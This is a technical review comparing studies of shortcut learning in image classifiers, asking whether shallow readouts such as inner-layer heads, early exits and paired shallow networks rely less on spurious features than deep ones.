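In the diagnostic behind DEDIER, heads on early layers misclassified nearly every conflicting example. Other experiments seem to show the opposite, with the shallower computation relying less on the shortcut. But depending on the experiment, "shallow" can refer to a linear head on an inner layer of a trained network, an exit where a network can classify an image before its final layer, or a small network trained alongside a deeper one.

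### New heads on a finished network

In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) froze trained networks and fitted a linear head to each layer's output. For Waterbirds and CelebA, they used five ResNet-50s per dataset, which Kirichenko and colleagues had trained in the standard way. Each head received every value in its layer's grid, without averaging over positions.

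In one version of the experiment, the heads learned from the same biased images as the network. In the other, they learned from held-out images with equal numbers from each group, as in last-layer retraining. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Original network | Biased images, last layer | Biased images, best inner layer | Balanced images, last layer | Balanced images, best inner layer |
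|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 79.4 | 87.1 | 92.9 | 93.0 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 56.0 | 82.0 | 88.6 | 89.7 |

With biased images, the best inner layer beat the last layer by about 8 points on Waterbirds and 26 on CelebA. (The paper's introduction lists the CelebA gain as 20%.) On a version of CelebA with several shortcuts, the gain was 25 points, from 20.8% to 46.0%. The inner heads did slightly better than Just Train Twice on both datasets in the table, although the network beneath them never changed.

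The advantage almost disappears when the head is trained on balanced images, because the last layer still contains the core features, as Kirichenko and colleagues had found. A head trained on biased images makes little use of these features, and Uselis and Oh suggest that this is because the network has memorised its rare training examples. For example, the last layer may place blond men from the training set among the other blond people, but place new blond men elsewhere. A new head would then make few errors on the blond men in the training set, so its training would do little to correct for gender.

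To test this, they measured how far new images of a group $g$ lie from its training images, compared with how far the training images lie from each other:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \left|1 - \frac{\text{dist}(\text{train}_g, \text{test}_g)}{\text{dist}(\text{train}_g, \text{train}_g)}\right|,$$

where dist is the mean squared distance between two sets of layer outputs. A score of zero means that the new images are no further away than the training images are from each other. On CelebA, the rare groups had much higher scores in the last layer than in the inner layers, as memorisation would predict. Fitting the heads to biased images that the network had never seen would be a more direct test.

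### Which layers won

Uselis and Oh count eight layers in a ResNet. Judging by their list of its parts, layers 4 to 7 are the four stages and layer 8 is the averaging step after them. The layer sizes they give for a ResNet-18 fit this reading, since layers 5 to 8 have 8,192, 4,096, 2,048 and 512 values, which match the second, third and fourth stages and the final average.

On Waterbirds, layer 7 scored highest, at 86.7% after training on biased images. A head at that layer still uses every residual block, so the gain over the last layer came from skipping the averaging step, not from using less of the network. Skipping it may help because a head on the full grid can weight positions differently, for example by ignoring the corners of the picture.

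On CelebA, the better readout was indeed shallower. It reached 80.6% at layer 5 of a ResNet-50, the end of the second stage, after seven of the network's sixteen blocks. On coloured digits, the best layer of a ResNet-18 was layer 6, the end of the third stage.

Inner layers also have more values than the last one, which might give their heads an advantage. When Uselis and Oh reduced every layer to 512 values on noisy CIFAR-10 images, layer 6 still did best, at 74.6% compared with 69.9% for the last layer. They did not repeat this check on Waterbirds or CelebA, where a head before the averaging step has 49 times as many inputs as one after it, compared with four times as many on CIFAR-10.

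They chose the layer using validation images that represented the shift. Accuracy on ordinary test images generally rose with depth, so someone without such validation images would probably have picked one of the last layers.

### Letting images leave early

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022), in *OccamNets*, built networks that use only as much depth as each image needs. Their main version is a slightly narrower ResNet-18 with an exit after each of its four stages. Each exit has two convolutional layers followed by a classifier and a gate. The gate learns to predict whether the classifier's answer is correct. At test time, an image leaves at the first exit whose gate gives a probability of at least 0.5.

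During training, every image passes through the whole network. If an exit classified all its training images correctly, its gate would learn to release every image, so Shrestha and colleagues stop setting new targets for a gate once its exit reaches a chosen accuracy.

No image leaves at the exit after the first stage. That exit is there to learn the shortcut. Its loss on each image has the weight $p^3$, where $p$ is the probability it gives the true class, so it concentrates on images it already finds easy. Each later exit gives an image the weight

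$$1 - g + 0.1,$$

where $g$ is the previous gate's score. An image that the previous exit finds hard can count up to eleven times as much as an easy one. This resembles DEDIER's weighting.

An extra loss also trains the network to base its answer on fewer parts of the image. It pushes the class probabilities towards uniform at positions that give the true class less than average support. The feature sieve's forgetting loss also pushes probabilities towards uniform, but it applies to the head's prediction for the whole image.

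Shrestha and colleagues tested the design on three biased datasets, Biased MNIST, COCO-on-Places and BAR. In Biased MNIST, six properties, including the digit's colour and size, the background texture and nearby letters, each match the digit's class 95% of the time. COCO-on-Places consists of photographed objects pasted onto scenes, and in training most of the scenes match the object's class. The table gives accuracy in per cent on test images where the shortcuts no longer help.

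| Version | Biased MNIST | COCO-on-Places | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 36.8 | 35.6 | 51.3 |
| Full OccamNet | 65.0 | 43.4 | 52.6 |
| One exit, at the end | 35.9 | 35.0 | not tested |
| No loss on weak positions | 48.2 | 37.1 | not tested |
| Equal weights for all images | 66.3 | 40.8 | not tested |

The gain is large on Biased MNIST and moderate on COCO-on-Places, but on BAR it is within the variation between runs. Both the extra exits and the loss on weak positions contribute to the gains. The weighting similar to DEDIER's adds 2.6 points on COCO-on-Places and nothing on Biased MNIST.

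In their BAR experiment, Shrestha and colleagues started from networks pretrained on 100 ImageNet classes and found that accuracy was 15 to 20 points lower without pretraining. Standard training without pretraining would therefore reach 31 to 36%, a range that includes the 35.3% baseline Tiwari and Shenoy used in one of their feature sieve comparisons on BAR. This supports the suspicion that their baseline did not start from pretrained weights.

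### The exits are not less biased than the full network

The extra exits in OccamNets seem to help by changing what the network learns in training, rather than by letting many images exit early, because the final exit does at least as well as the shallower ones. On Biased MNIST, sending every image to the same exit gave 65.1% accuracy after the second stage and 65.5% after both the third and the fourth. On BAR, the exit after the second stage was 5 points worse than the final one.

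COCO-on-Places is the partial exception. The table shows one run, with accuracy in per cent.

| Exit after | Matching backgrounds, all images | Unbiased backgrounds, all images | Share of unbiased images leaving here | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 67.2 | 11.2 | none | none |
| Stage 2 | 81.1 | 40.1 | 39.4 | 27.5 |
| Stage 3 | 84.0 | 41.6 | 14.5 | 55.4 |
| Stage 4 | 85.3 | 39.4 | 46.1 | 49.2 |

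Between the third and fourth stages, accuracy rises by 1.3 points with matching backgrounds and falls by 2.2 points with unbiased ones. This is consistent with the last stage relying more on the background, but with only 900 test images the differences could be due to chance.

The rest of the table fits the early-readout findings. After the first stage, the exit gets 67.2% with matching backgrounds and 11.2% with unbiased ones, about the same as the 11.1% expected from guessing among nine classes. It evidently uses the background and almost nothing about the object. Because the exit's gradient never reached the first stage, the result shows that this stage makes the background easy to read. It doesn't show that an ordinary early head would be as biased, since this exit's training encouraged it to use the background.

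The gate after the second stage makes confident mistakes like those of DEDIER's early heads. On unbiased backgrounds, the exit correctly classified only 27.5% of the images the gate released, but it would have correctly classified roughly 48% of those the gate passed on. With matching backgrounds, it correctly classified 94.7% of the released images. The gate had apparently learned to rely on familiar backgrounds, which made its selection worse than chance when those backgrounds were misleading.

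OccamNets also helped least with some of the simplest shortcuts. On Biased MNIST, the accuracy gap between digits with the usual colour and digits with an unusual one fell only from 46 to 35 points, so the network still depended on colour. The equivalent gap for nearby letters, which are more complex but lie in a different part of the image, fell from 11 points to zero because the network had become better at ignoring distracting regions.

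### Skin disease and differences between patient groups

Chiu, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Fairness Through Fair Multi-Exit Framework for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis*, also found that deeper readouts were more biased. They attached four extra classifiers to a ResNet-18 that diagnoses skin lesions and to a VGG-11 that distinguishes 114 skin conditions. Each image gets its prediction from the first classifier that gives some class a probability of at least 0.999.

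The argument for early exits rests on a measure of how thoroughly features from different patient groups mix. In the ResNet-18, the mixing of men's and women's features fell by about 1.1% from one classifier position to the next. Deeper features also separated diseases better, so they were more accurate but carried more information about the patient's group.

The early exits made the model's errors more even across gender and skin tone. A score for the difference in error rates between men and women fell from 0.022 to 0.016, and the same score for skin tone fell from 0.182 to 0.160. Part of this came from worse results for the group that had done better. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.746 to 0.733 for women and rose only from 0.723 to 0.726 for men. Average F1 fell from 0.546 to 0.517 for dark skin and rose from 0.473 to 0.514 for light skin.

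This is a difference in accuracy between groups, not evidence of a shortcut. Chiu and colleagues don't show that sex or skin tone predicts the diagnosis in training but not at test time. A classifier can do worse on one group because it was trained on fewer pictures of that group, or because a condition is harder to see on their skin.

Their own tests also give little reason to credit the shallow layers. In a version that also pruned the network, raising the confidence threshold, which sends more images to the deeper classifiers, improved both accuracy and fairness. No single classifier, shallow or deep, spread its errors more evenly than the mixture of exits.

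### A deep and a shallow network trained together

In DeNetDM, Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues argue that deeper networks are more likely to rely on shortcuts because depth favours low-rank features. A feature's rank is the number of independent directions along which it varies in the data, so a colour that varies along two independent directions has rank 2.

Their first theorem compares the rank of the aligned and conflicting sets of examples. Among aligned examples, the shortcut hardly varies within a class, so it takes up fewer directions. If the core feature varies equally in both sets and the two features use separate directions, the aligned set's rank is no higher than the conflicting set's.

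The second theorem concerns features that predict the label equally well. The chance that feature $i$, with rank $r_i$, is still present at depth $d$ has the bound

$$\pi_i(d) = O\!\left(\rho_d \, r_i^{-d}\right),$$

where $\rho_d$ is the effective number of directions available at that depth. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues take from earlier work that this number shrinks in deeper layers. With a shortcut of rank 2 and a core feature of rank 4, the bound for the core feature is 8 times lower at depth 3 and 32 times lower at depth 5. A shallow network has room for both features, while a deep one may keep only the shortcut.

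The two theorems don't quite fit together, because the first is about the rank of sets of examples, while the second requires the shortcut itself to have a lower rank than the core feature. For coloured digits, the paper assumes this because a digit's shape takes more information to describe than its colour. In Waterbirds, the shortcut is a whole landscape, and it is far from obvious that a landscape has a lower rank than a bird.

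The proof also contradicts itself, because one lemma concludes that a feature's chance of survival increases with its rank, and the next concludes from the same formula that it decreases. A simpler argument gives the decrease that the paper needs. If each layer loses each direction with probability $\varepsilon$, and a feature is useful only while all $r$ of its directions remain, it survives $d$ layers with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{rd}$. With a 10% loss per layer, a feature of rank 2 would survive seven layers 23% of the time and one of rank 4 only 5% of the time. But training doesn't discard directions at random, so this argument is more an intuition about untrained networks than a prediction about trained ones.

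Measurements on untrained networks agree with this. In networks of three, four and five layers, both colour and digit became harder to decode from the last hidden layer as depth increased, and decoding accuracy fell faster for the digit. Once training began, colour quickly became easy to decode at every depth, but the digit was easier to decode in the three-layer network than in the five-layer one.

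The method then trains a deep and a shallow network as a pair. It adds their features and passes the sum to one shared linear classifier $f$:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(\phi_{\text{deep}}(x) + \phi_{\text{shallow}}(x))\big).$$

This amounts to multiplying the two networks' class probabilities and rescaling the result. Once the deep network predicts the label from colour, the remaining errors are mostly on examples whose colour conflicts with the digit, and the shallow network can reduce those errors only by learning the digit. To test one network, the researchers leave out the other's features.

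The table gives accuracy in per cent when 1% of the training images are conflicting. In corrupted CIFAR-10, each class usually has its own kind of corruption, such as blur or snow.

| Dataset | Networks in the pair | First network: conflicting / aligned | Second network: conflicting / aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 5 layers and 5 layers | 44.9 / 74.9 | 17.3 / 88.6 |
| Coloured digits | 5 layers and 3 layers | 1.9 / 99.9 | 83.2 / 88.3 |
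| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 and ResNet-20 | 19.5 / 85.8 | 24.4 / 87.0 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 and 3 layers | 3.0 / 99.3 | 38.5 / 76.7 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 and ResNet-32 | 3.5 / 97.2 | 30.9 / 81.7 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 and ResNet-8 | 9.4 / 98.6 | 20.3 / 59.9 |

When the two networks differ in depth, the deeper one learns the shortcut and the shallower one learns more of the core feature. When their depths are equal, how they divide the features varies widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 22 points on conflicting examples. The number of weights doesn't explain the pattern, because the shallower network learned more of the core feature whether it had more or fewer weights than the deeper one.

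A third network then learns from this pair and becomes the final classifier. With 1% conflicting examples, it reached 85.2% on coloured digits, compared with 50.3% for standard training, and 44.2% on corrupted CIFAR-10, compared with 25.8%. The method works, but that doesn't mean shallow networks are less biased in general.

Whether a network prefers the shortcut depends on its depth relative to its partner's. ResNet-20 took the shortcut when paired with a three-layer network, but the deeper ResNet-32 learned more of the core feature when paired with ResNet-50. If a certain depth made a network prefer shortcuts, ResNet-32 should have been at least as biased as ResNet-20.

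Even the size of the difference in depth isn't a reliable guide. In further tests with pairs of simple networks, accuracy on conflicting examples was 87.4% and 91.2% with a difference of four layers, 80.5% and 69.6% with a difference of two, and 72.2% and 80.4% with a difference of one. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues conclude that a larger difference separates the features better. That holds for four layers, but a difference of two wasn't consistently better than a difference of one.

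### How much of the conflict is real

The experiments differ from the early-readout diagnostic in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Training before the test | Position of the shallow readout | Basis for choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari and colleagues, diagnostic | one epoch | each layer of a ResNet-18 | no choice needed |
| Uselis and Oh, CelebA | full | end of stage 2 in a ResNet-50 | accuracy on validation images with known groups |
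| Shrestha and colleagues | full, together with the exits | stage 2 of a ResNet-18, plus two convolutional layers | the gate's score for each image |
| Chiu and colleagues | full, together with the exits | four inner positions | confidence on each image |
| Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues | full, with a deeper partner | end of a separate network | tuning on unbiased images |

The layer that gave the best readout of conflicting examples changed with training time, which resolves an apparent contradiction. The last layer was best after one epoch, but an inner layer did better after full training. Memorisation can explain the change, because a network has had little chance to memorise its rare examples after one epoch. It would also explain why early heads stay useful to DEDIER after the final output has stopped making errors on those examples.

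The position of the readout resolves another apparent conflict. The best heads in Uselis and Oh's experiments were at the end of the second stage or later, while DEDIER's heads on Waterbirds and CelebA were at the end of the first. Both results are compatible with readouts working best in the middle layers. The core feature only becomes readable there, and the last layer fits the biased training set too closely.

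DeNetDM's result doesn't contradict the diagnostic either, because its shallow network is trained alongside a second network that learns the shortcut. The small network that Dagaev and colleagues trained without such a second network relied heavily on the shortcut. In DeNetDM, too, colour became easier to decode before the digit did in both networks. The shallow network shifted to the digit only as the other came to rely on colour.

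A smaller gap between aligned and conflicting examples can also be a side effect of low accuracy. A network that guessed at random would have no gap. In the table of pairs, ResNet-8 has a smaller gap than ResNet-32 (40 points versus 51), but it is less accurate on both kinds of example. Part of the improvement in the skin-disease results likewise came from lower scores for the better-served group. This concern doesn't apply to the inner heads on CelebA, because their accuracy on the worst group rose by 26 points.

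The theory behind DeNetDM remains hard to reconcile with the diagnostic. If complex features tend to get lost with depth, the bird in a Waterbirds image should be easiest to read near the input, but in the diagnostic, errors on conflicting examples were fewest at the last layer. The theorem treats every feature as a set of directions that is present at the start and can only disappear, so it doesn't cover features that a network builds up over several layers, such as the outline of a bird.

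The other real conflict is on CelebA, where DEDIER's early head seemed to miss well over half of the blond men, while a linear head after the second stage of a ResNet-50 classified at least 80% of every group correctly despite training on the same biased data. Some of the difference may come from the linear head's size, about 400,000 inputs for an image 224 pixels wide, and from tuning on the worst group. The extra depth probably matters too, although each position in the feature map at that stage still depends on a patch only 91 pixels across, slightly smaller than at the end of the second stage in a ResNet-18.

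This result fits better with the measurements by Tsoy and Konstantinov, in which most of the harm from gender occurred in the last two stages. A head after the second stage avoids that harm, and earlier heads may make errors mostly because blond men are rare.

The best depth for finding a shortcut also varies between datasets with a different tool, SpRAy, which groups images by which parts of the network's features influenced its answer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested SpRAy at several depths. For a simple shortcut, background brightness, layer 6 separated the groups more clearly than layer 12, the second-to-last layer. For smiling faces in CelebA and two sets of medical images, the best results usually came from one of the last layers before the output.
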